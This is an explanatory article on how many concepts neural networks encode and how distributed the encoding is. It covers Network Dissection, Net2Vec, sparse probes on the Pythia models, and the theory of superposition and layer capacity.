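# How many concepts neural networks encode, and how distributed the encoding is as models grow

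## What does it mean for a network to encode a concept, and for the encoding to be distributed?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a simple function to that sum, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training sets the weights. The weights determine the pattern of activation that an input produces, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism.

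After training, many units in a neural network respond to things a person can name, such as dogs, French text or the past tense, even though nobody assigned the units these meanings. A concept is a nameable property of the input like these. A feature is any property that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. The number of concepts a network encodes is a separate quantity from the number of units it uses for each concept, and both may change as networks grow.

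The easiest examples come from image classifiers. These are mostly convolutional networks, where a unit is a filter, a small detector that the network applies at every position in the image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the units of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One family of units in an early layer responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit detects curves at a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A later unit responds to dog heads from any angle. These units are called monosemantic because, as far as anyone can tell, each responds to one thing. Another unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things, in this case cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images that activated it as strongly as possible, they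 found whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no visual feature common to all of them.

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), show the same mixture. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that is active on French text and almost nowhere else. They also found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security", a phrase with a meaning that neither word has alone. Each of the three also responds to many unrelated word sequences, some of them more strongly than the phrase, so none identifies the phrase by itself. The sum of their activations, however, separates it almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

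That sum is an example of a direction. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers for each input, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per unit. A direction in this activation space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is a direction along one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works from the hypothesis that networks mostly represent features as directions. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the layer's activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The evidence for the hypothesis is good, though nobody has shown that it covers everything a network represents.

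### When does a concept count as encoded?

The usual test is whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can detect the concept from the activations. This test is weaker than it looks. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a layer with a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circles or red squares. A probe can learn to detect red without error by adding up the red units. Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that the layer has a "red" feature, but a researcher who counts every concept a probe can detect would count red, along with many other groupings of the same units.

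The labels pose a second difficulty. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, separates a concept's extension (the set of things that fall under it) from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Researchers specify concepts with labelled examples, which pin down part of the extension but leave the meaning open. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane, and the labelled photographs would not reveal the difference.

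Switching a unit off (ablation) gives better evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron at zero, the model got worse at predicting French and hardly changed on other text. But they would not claim to have proved the neuron monosemantic. It also fires on French names in English text, and ruling out rare additional triggers would mean searching billions of tokens. Any count of encoded concepts therefore depends on the test used, and counts made with different tests are not comparable.

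### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. They call it distributed if each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

They illustrated this with a small simulation in which a network had to map 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through an intermediate layer of 20 units. Although there were enough units to give each word its own, the learning procedure found a code in which each word used many units and shared each of them with many other words. The trained network got 99.9% of its answers right. Removing any one intermediate unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words, but it didn't lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with one unit removed, the network failed 140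 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

Olah distinguishes between kinds of distributed code using coloured shapes, an example he borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects, and the network receives one object at a time.

| Code | Units in the layer | Active units per object (mean) | Objects per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
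| One unit for each coloured shape | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit for each colour, one for each shape | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| An arbitrary four-digit binary code | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Olah calls the code with colour units and shape units "composition". It uses two units to represent a red square, but each unit has a plain meaning, so the code is purely local, with one unit per concept, if the concepts are colours and shapes rather than whole objects. The binary code represents more objects than it has units, no unit means anything in particular, and a weighted sum of the four units will not in general pick out a colour. This is an extreme form of superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. In the milder form that interests most researchers, features have directions that overlap slightly, and the network tolerates some interference between them.

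Superposition produces polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without it, although people often treat the two as the same thing. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units, so some units must respond to several features. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a layer with 10,000 units that represents only ten features. If the directions for those features run at an angle to the unit axes, individual units will respond to several features even though the layer has enough units to give each feature its own.

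### Why a count of units depends on the basis

The number of units that encode a concept depends on the choice of axes, called the basis. Suppose a layer has two units and encodes "dog" as activation (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1). This is a local code, since each concept uses one unit. Rotating both activations by 45 degrees changes "dog" to (0.71, 0.71) and "cat" to (−0.71, 0.71), so each concept now uses both units. The rotation loses no information, because the two directions are still at right angles and the next layer can reverse it.

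In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues counted the distinct visual concepts that matched individual units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Then they applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again. The rotation lost no information, since it can be undone, but the count fell by 80%. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss in both of the networks they rotated. So training had produced the match between concepts and units, whereas earlier work had suggested that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of them.

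Elhage and colleagues explain when to expect features to line up with individual units. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The function treats the axes, one per unit, differently from all other directions, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Such a layer has a privileged basis. The feed-forward layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, have one. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, does not, and its coordinates are close to arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues probed feed-forward neurons for this reason. In the residual stream, it makes sense to count directions, because the number of units per concept means very little there.

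### Number of concepts, units per concept, concepts per unit

Once the basis is fixed, a simple piece of bookkeeping links the quantities. Draw a grid with a row for each concept and a column for each unit, and mark a cell whenever that unit takes part in encoding that concept. Counting the marks by row and by column must give the same total:

concepts × mean units per concept = units × mean concepts per unit

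Networks plausibly have many more concepts to encode than units to encode them with. If a layer of 1,000 units encodes 5,000 concepts with 10 units each, there are 50,000 concept-unit pairs, so each unit helps encode 50 concepts on average. If a larger layer of 2,000 units encodes 20,000 concepts, again with 10 units each, there are 200,000 pairs, or 100 concepts per unit. Whether the larger layer's code is more distributed depends on the measure. The number of units per concept is the same, the share of the layer that each concept uses is half as large (0.5% instead of 1%), and the number of concepts per unit is twice as large.

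The average number of concepts per unit can rise while the average number of units per concept falls. If the larger layer used only 6 units for each of its 20,000 concepts, each unit would help encode an average of 60 concepts, up from 50, even though each concept would be more concentrated. This happens when the number of concepts grows fast enough relative to the number of units to outweigh the drop in units per concept.

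The identity is arithmetic and cannot settle anything about real networks by itself. It holds only if the same rule is used to fill in the marks on both sides, and several rules are reasonable. For example, one can mark the units that respond to an object or the units needed to tell it apart from the others. In the binary code above, an object switches on two units on average, but telling it apart from the other 15 takes all four, since a silent unit also carries information. The identity also covers only the concepts on the researcher's list. Gurnee and colleagues probed for a little over 100, and a unit that helps encode two of those may help encode thousands of others.

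### Three senses of "more distributed"

The claim that larger networks encode concepts in a more distributed way can mean at least three things: reading out a concept takes more units, each unit helps encode more concepts, or removing one unit does less damage. All three occurred together in the 1986 simulation, which may be part of why people use the word "distributed" for all of them.

A code's resistance to damage depends on its redundancy, which can't be inferred from how many units are needed to read out an object or how many objects share a unit. In the four-unit binary code, every unit is heavily shared, and losing one leaves the 16 objects in eight pairs that the remaining units can't tell apart. In the 16-unit local code, losing one unit affects only one object. If every unit in the local code has a spare copy, losing one unit affects no objects, even though one unit is still enough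 to read out any object and each unit still represents only one.

In language models, readout and ablation can give different answers about how distributed a concept is. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, classifiers that may use at most k neurons, on models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same accuracy, although size made little difference for some groups of concepts, such as parts of speech. By this measure, concepts became somewhat less distributed as models grew, but ablation suggested the opposite. Switching off one French neuron raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. This is weak evidence, because it compares only one neuron in each model, and the smallest model has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons while the largest has some 524,000.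 Redundancy would explain both results, since a sparse probe needs only the smallest sufficient set of neurons and can leave out others that carry the same information.

### What "larger" means, and the Pythia models

"Larger" is also ambiguous, because a network can grow in width (more units in each layer), depth (more layers) or parameters (the weights, which increase with both). Widening a network increases its parameters faster than its units, because each unit added to a layer connects to every unit in the neighbouring layers.

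Many of the experiments on size use Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI built for such comparisons. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, then trained all eight again on a version of the text without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model, closely spaced at the start of training, so that researchers can follow a concept through training as well as across sizes.

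| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

The last column counts parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend this count as the measure of model size. From the 70M model to the 6.9B model, width grows eightfold, the number of feed-forward neurons more than fortyfold, and this parameter count about 340-fold. If the number of encoded concepts grew as fast as the parameter count, each neuron would have to help encode far more concepts, or fewer neurons would have to encode each concept. If it grew only as fast as the number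 of neurons, both the concepts per neuron and the neurons per concept could stay the same.

The Pythia models are all trained on the same text, so a difference between two of them can come from width or depth, but not from the data. Width and depth mostly rise together, except in the step from 410M to 1.0B, where width doubles while the number of layers drops from 24 to 16. A quantity that depends mainly on depth should therefore reverse its trend at that step.

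## How many filters does one concept need?

Before comparing small and large networks, researchers need a way to measure how many units a network uses to encode a concept. In early work between 2017 and 2019, researchers mostly studied image classifiers and started with a list of labelled concepts. For example, people marked where the dogs were in thousands of photographs, and researchers then looked for filters that were active in the same places.

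### Matching one filter to one concept

For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues merged five labelled image collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

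For each image, a filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid with one number per position. The method scores filter k against concept c as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and keep the pixels above Tₖ. These pixels form the filter's mask, Mₖ(x), for image x.
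4. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the region that people labelled as c, by computing the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

5. Call the filter a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over the images that have labels of the same kind as c. A layer's score is the number of concepts with at least one detector in that layer.

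Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the filter's mask covers about 5,000. Dogs cover 20,000 pixels, including 3,000 of the mask's. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.14, and the filter counts as a dog detector. It would still count if only 970 of the mask's pixels fell on dogs and about four fifths fell on other things.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained. The example suggests a partial explanation. Because the mask is so small, a filter that fired only on dogs could score at most 0.25, while one that fired at random would score about 0.004. A score of 0.04 is therefore well above chance but weak evidence that the filter is specific to dogs. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every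 network but leaves the networks in the same order. This supports using the score to make comparisons, as they did between a standard layer and a wider one, but not to count concepts in absolute terms.

Human raters also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. Raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer. Other raters then judged descriptions of those 194 filters, and accepted 91% of the ones written by people and 71% of the ones produced by the method. The automatic labels are therefore decent for this layer, but clearly worse than a person's.

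The method can't measure how distributed a concept is, because it tests only one filter at a time. If five filters together pick out a concept that none of them picks out alone, the method doesn't count it. Bau and colleagues expected such cases and deliberately left them out. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, only about a quarter of the concepts on the list match any filter. The rest may be missing from the network or spread over several filters.

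### Letting the filters combine

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested the second possibility in *Net2Vec*. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene, so the network must encode at least some concepts with combinations of filters. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, whose five convolutional layers have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 filters. They used 1,189 of the Broden concepts, 682 of which had pixel labels.

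For each concept they learned a weight for every filter in a layer. In the segmentation task, the weighted filters had to mark the concept's pixels:

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ(x) is the filter's activation map, and the bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the same 0.5% threshold as before and 0 elsewhere. σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above ½. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives the single-filter method.

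Training chooses the weights that minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σₓ [α · M · L_c + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L_c)]

where N is the number of images, L_c is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the expression is added up over pixels. The quantity 1 − α is the average share of an image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 2% of an image on average, α is 0.98, so each dog pixel carries 49 times the weight of a background pixel. Without this correction, marking everything as background would score well. Fong and Vedaldi call the loss a weighted cross-entropy, although the formula has no logarithms.

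In the classification task, the probe predicts only whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It averages each filter's activation over the image, applies learned weights and adds a constant. Half the test images contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi first trained a probe on the whole layer. They then kept the F filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained a new probe on those, repeating this for different values of F. This gives an upper bound on the number of filters needed, since the filters with the largest weights in the full probe aren't necessarily the best set of F filters. The sparse probes later used on language models use the same idea.

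### What the combinations showed

On average, combinations of filters outperformed single filters in every layer and on both tasks. In the fifth layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts in segmentation and 88% in classification. Combinations scored up to four times higher even for colours, which seem like an easy case for a single filter.

The exceptions mostly reflect the data more than the network. Of the 133 concepts that the combination classified worse in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, which is very few for fitting 256 weights. The segmentation results are harder to interpret, because the share of exceptions rises from 8% in the first layer to 24% in the fifth. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the rise to small objects, which are hard to locate on the coarse grids of later layers. But individual filters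 in later layers also match objects better, which could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Even the best single filter for a concept can be a poor detector of it. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* (Fong and Vedaldi) ranks images by how strongly they activate the best "train" filter, and the first photograph of a train comes 27th. For both dogs and trains, the best filter gets an IoU of zero on many individual images, often because its activation never reaches the threshold. The dataset-wide IoU hides these failures because it pools the pixels of all the images.

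The number of filters needed varied widely. In classification, accuracy stopped improving by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, though scenes came close to their best accuracy with about 15. In segmentation, the average score peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 (half the layer) for colours, which are the simplest of these concepts to a person.

These figures depend on the task as well as the concept. Materials peaked at 8 filters in segmentation, yet in classification they needed considerably more filters than scenes did. Some peaks also come from how the probe was trained. Extra filters can't remove information, so when a score falls after its peak, the probe has overfitted or failed to find good weights. In the supplement, "aeroplane" and "sofa" keep improving with more filters, "bird" and "cow" peak early and then decline slightly, and "bottle"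 and "chair" do best with one filter. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the result for bottles and chairs to overfitting and to labels that came from more than one image collection, so it doesn't show that AlexNet has a local code for chairs.

A probe may also detect a concept through things that tend to appear with it. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights learned for different concepts and found that the closest matches to "bedroom" in classification were "headboard" and "bed". For "dog", the closest were "muzzle" and "paw" in classification but "cat" and "horse" in segmentation. A bedroom probe that uses 15 filters may mostly be adding up evidence for furniture. That would be closer to what Olah calls composition than to his binary code, but the accuracy curve would look the same in both cases.

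### How many concepts share a filter

To study how concepts share filters, Fong and Vedaldi recorded the best single filter for each concept and counted how many concepts each filter was best for. The average count is just the number of concepts divided by the number of filters, so the distribution is more informative. In segmentation, the average is 10.7 in the first layer, which has 682 concepts for 64 filters, and 2.7 in the fifth. But about 15% of first-layer filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, or at least 30 in classification. In nearly every layer, a substantial share of filters were not the best for any concept.

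The best filter for a concept may still detect it poorly. The supplement lists 25 concepts for first-layer filter 19, from "aquarium" with an IoU of 0.25 down to "wave" with 0.0000. Only seven of the 25 pass the 0.04 cutoff from *Network Dissection*. Those seven include aquariums, swimming pools, pool tables and the sea, so the filter may just respond to a blue-green colour. Counting it as helping to encode all 25 concepts would greatly exaggerate how much concepts share filters.

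Fong and Vedaldi also give a stricter list. In the fifth layer, 13 of the 256 filters reached an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts, on both the training and the validation images. Four examples are:

| Filter | Concepts, with IoU on validation images |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep (0.21), horse (0.21), cow (0.20) |
| 109 | dog (0.19), cat (0.17) |
| 55 | tunnel (0.21), washing machine (0.18) |
| 248 | labyrinth (0.28), swirly (0.18), bicycle (0.18), steering wheel (0.15), paisley (0.15) |

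Filter 66 appears to respond to the torsos of grazing animals, and filter 248 to circular, swirling patterns. Each looks like a detector for a single visual property that has no label in Broden. The cats and cars that activate the polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 share no such property. A filter that matches several labels may therefore be polysemantic, or it may detect one property that the labels don't capture.

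### An early claim about "more distributed" networks

Fong and Vedaldi also compared networks trained on labelled categories with self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, for example by tracking objects through video or predicting sounds. Combining filters raised scores five- to sixfold in the self-supervised networks, compared with two- to fourfold in the others. Fong and Vedaldi took this to suggest that self-supervised networks encode the Broden concepts "more distributedly".

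The ratio is weak support for this because it is large whenever the best single filter scores poorly. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 is a fivefold improvement, while going from 0.1 to 0.3 is only threefold, even though it adds five times as much to the score. The self-supervised networks also all used the AlexNet design, so the result concerns the effect of the training task, not of size.

The comparison of different designs can't show the effect of network size either, because the resolution of the activation map was enough to change which network did better. GoogLeNet did worse than VGG16, another image classifier, when the test used a late GoogLeNet layer with a 7 × 7 grid. It did better than VGG16 when the test used an earlier layer with a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as VGG16's.

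### Units and concepts in text networks

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Text has no pixels to label, so they took their candidate concepts from the training text. Their classifiers had four layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, and their translation models had 15 encoder layers of 1,024 units each.

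For each unit, they found the ten training sentences that activated it most and split them into morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), words and phrases. They then repeated each candidate until it filled a text of average sentence length, so "the ball" became "the ball the ball the ball...". Each candidate's score was the unit's average activation on this text, and the three highest-scoring candidates became the unit's concepts. Repeating the candidates keeps long phrases from scoring higher just because they contain more text.

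One unit in a translation model aligned with "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another with "what", "who" and "where". Units also activated more on sentences that contained their concepts than on random sentences, so the matches weren't only a product of the artificial text.

This procedure assigns three concepts to each unit but lets the number of units per concept vary. In the last layer of a classifier, 512 units with three concepts each give 1,536 pairs. If these pairs covered 500 concepts, each concept would have about three units on average. That average would double if the researchers kept six concepts per unit and the pairs still covered 500 concepts. The average therefore depends partly on how many concepts the researchers keep per unit, but it can still be informative that some concepts aligned with many units and others with few or none.

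To explain these differences, Na and colleagues tested whether concepts get more units when they occur more often in the training text, and whether they get more when they matter more for the task. They measured how much a concept matters by replacing it with meaningless characters and recording the change in the model's loss. In the last layer of a classifier that sorted news stories by topic, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.73 with frequency and 0.49 with the effect on the loss. In a straight-line fit, frequency would account for about half the variation, and the effect on the loss for about a quarter.

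The method probably produces some of the correlation with frequency by itself. A concept becomes a candidate only if it appears in one of a unit's top ten sentences, and common words have more chances to appear there. Frequency and importance may also go together, and the separate correlations don't show how much each contributes. Still, a network may use different numbers of units for different concepts, depending on how common or useful they are. If so, the average number of units per concept depends on which concepts are on the list, and a list of common words could give a higher average than a list of rare ones, even in the same network.

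"Units per concept" also means something different here than in Net2Vec. Na and colleagues count the units that respond to a concept, whereas Fong and Vedaldi look for how many a probe needs. The first number can be much larger if many of the units are redundant.

### When one concept takes several forms

Net2Vec learns one set of weights for each concept and applies it to every image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that this hides whether a network encodes nearby and distant cars differently, and whether its codes for "car" and "truck" overlap.

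Their alternative is to learn a separate set of weights for each image. Net2Vec learns one vector v to minimise the total loss over all training images, while the local method minimises the loss on a single image. The resulting vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), is used to separate the car in one photograph from its background. Clustering the vectors from many photographs shows whether the concept has one typical code or several.

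Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to six vision networks, three convolutional and three transformer-based. The vectors for "car" fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In an early transformer layer of DETR, a network that locates objects in images, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. They also found that a global probe trained on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups.

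This affects any count of filters per concept. Suppose a network has three codes for cars at different distances, each using eight filters, two of which are common to all three codes. A probe that must find every car would need 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 filters, although no single car needs more than eight. The global count would make "car" look much more distributed than the code for any particular car. This effect may account for some of the 16 filters that Net2Vec reports for objects. Mikriukov and colleagues use 16 filters for all six networks in one of their comparison methods, although Fong and Vedaldi measured that figure on a single layer of AlexNet.

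Each local vector separates an object from one particular background, so a cat on a sofa and a cat beside a dog can get different vectors even if the network represents both cats in the same way. Some of the variety among the vectors therefore comes from the backgrounds. For the car example, the researchers also chose by hand where to cut the tree of clusters, so the data alone didn't determine the number of groups, which was three. They also kept Net2Vec's loss, which isn't convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. Because of these problems, the number of clusters shouldn't be treated as the number of codes, but the problems don't show that one vector is enough.

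### Concepts that nobody labelled

A filter that responds to something outside the list of concepts either looks uninterpretable or gets the nearest available label. *Network Dissection* labelled one filter "crosswalk" where people saw horizontal lines. The problem is worst in AlexNet's first layer, where raters accepted 82% of the descriptions people had written but only 37% of the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of these filters well.

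Na and colleagues took their candidate concepts from the morphemes, words and phrases in the training text. This makes the list much longer but doesn't remove the problem. They classed one unit as non-interpretable, though the sentences that activated it most were full of commas. Another unit seemed to respond to the tone of a review, which the method could capture only through phrases such as "very disappointing".

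The methods also limit how many concepts they can find. In a layer of 256 filters, *Network Dissection* can report at most 256 concepts, because it gives each filter only one label. Net2Vec avoids that limit by allowing combinations of filters, but it can't find more than the 1,189 concepts on its list, however many the network encodes.

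## How many concepts could a layer hold in principle?

We can derive a limit on what a layer can hold without listing the concepts. Suppose, as Elhage and colleagues do, that each feature is a direction in a layer with d units. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the layer has more than d features, some must overlap. Overlapping features interfere, meaning that a readout of one also picks up part of the others.

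Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. We can read a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and replacing negative values with zero gives the correct strengths. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when none are active. No readout can tell those two inputs apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

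*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, dark red and salmon pink land on the same point, because salmon pink is dark red plus equal amounts of red, green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if no colour contains more than two of these three. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has units only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

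### Interference between random directions

In a wide layer, even directions chosen at random overlap very little. Suppose each feature has a direction with d coordinates, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, so that every direction has length 1. The overlap between two directions (their dot product) is then a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability. This sum has mean 0 and variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, so the terms mostly cancel, leaving an overlap of typical size 1/√d.

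Now suppose that k other features are active, each with strength 1. (Here k counts active features, not the neurons in a sparse probe.) The readout for feature i is

readout = xᵢ + (sum of k overlaps)

The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d and the typical interference is √(k/d).

| Width d | 1 other active feature | 50 others | 200 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
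| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.11 |

An active feature contributes 1 to its own readout, so interference of 0.11 does little harm. If any readout above ½ counts as "active", then at a width of 4,096 with 50 active features, an inactive feature's readout exceeds ½ about three times in a million. A layer with a million features would have about three false positives per input. At a width of 16,384, it would have almost none.

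The total number of features, m, doesn't appear in √(k/d) and matters only because a larger collection is more likely to include a pair with an unusually large overlap. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that m directions with no overlap above μ exist whenever m is below e^(dμ²/4). Quadrupling the width raises this bound to the fourth power, so for μ = 0.1 it grows from about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 to about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 16,384.

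Choosing the directions more carefully than at random would not reduce their average squared overlap much. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of m directions of length 1, which averages about 1/d per pair when m is much larger than d, and random directions already achieve this. Theories that link superposition to the way a model's loss falls with width start from the same 1/d.

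### When training shares dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training would make use of this room. They generated artificial inputs, so they knew what the features were. Each input is a list x of m features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers and tries to restore it:

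h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and the network uses it both to write the feature and to read it. The bias b can subtract a small constant from each readout, which removes weak interference. Training minimises

loss = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

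Representing a feature lowers the loss, but interference with other features raises it. Without the ReLU, interference from an extra feature always raises the loss at least as much as representing that feature lowers it, so the network keeps the d most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. One network had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network learned to represent only the top five. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by placing pairs in opposite directions.

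The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and errors on feature 2 count I times as much as errors on feature 1. The network has three sensible options:

| Option | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Keep feature 1, drop feature 2 | I × p |
| Keep feature 2, drop feature 1 | p |
| Share: h = x₁ − x₂ | (1 + I) × p² |

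Sharing fails only when both features are active, because they then cancel. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are equally important, sharing has the lowest loss when p is below ½. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is best when p is below 1/11, or about 9%, and dropping feature 2 is better above that. If feature 2 is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but dropping feature 1 is better above it. These thresholds assume that the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, and a better estimate would lower them.

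Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. They also defined how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has D = ½. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, D clustered at fractions such as ⅔ (three features in a triangle), ½ and ⅖ (five in a pentagon). Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

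### How many dimensions m features need

The estimate √(k/d) describes typical inputs. On an unlucky input, all k overlaps shift a readout in the same direction, so overlaps of ordinary size add up to k/√d. For 50 active features at a width of 4,096, the total is 0.78 instead of 0.11.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a layer must be to rule out such failures. They required each of m features to be readable to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features. The width needed depends on the kind of readout allowed.

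If k of m features are active and any algorithm may be used to read them, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The algorithm finds the list of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), this recovery fails sharply when the number of measurements falls below about k log(m/k). The formula is plausible because specifying which features are active takes about k log(m/k) bits, and each dimension supplies a limited number of bits.

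A network can't run such a search in one step. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can immediately use only the features that a weighted sum can recover. For this linear readout, Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary.

The first half of the proof uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, k active features can't produce more than ε of interference. Random directions meet this condition once d reaches about log m / (ε/k)², which equals k² log m / ε².

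The second half is harder, because a feature's readout direction doesn't have to match the direction that represents it. The directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, for example, and a cat readout will still work perfectly if it is at right angles to "happy". It is therefore not enough to show that some of the m directions must overlap. The argument runs as follows:

1. Make an m × m table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others should be close to 0. Because everything passes through d dimensions, the table has rank at most d.
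2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table like this with low rank must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. The theorem also applies to any large enough part of the table, so if d is too small, every group of about m/4k features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. If every such group contains an interfering pair, there must be a great many pairs, and at least one readout must respond to 2k other features.
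4. At least k of those push the readout in the same direction. An input with exactly those k features active produces an error above ε.

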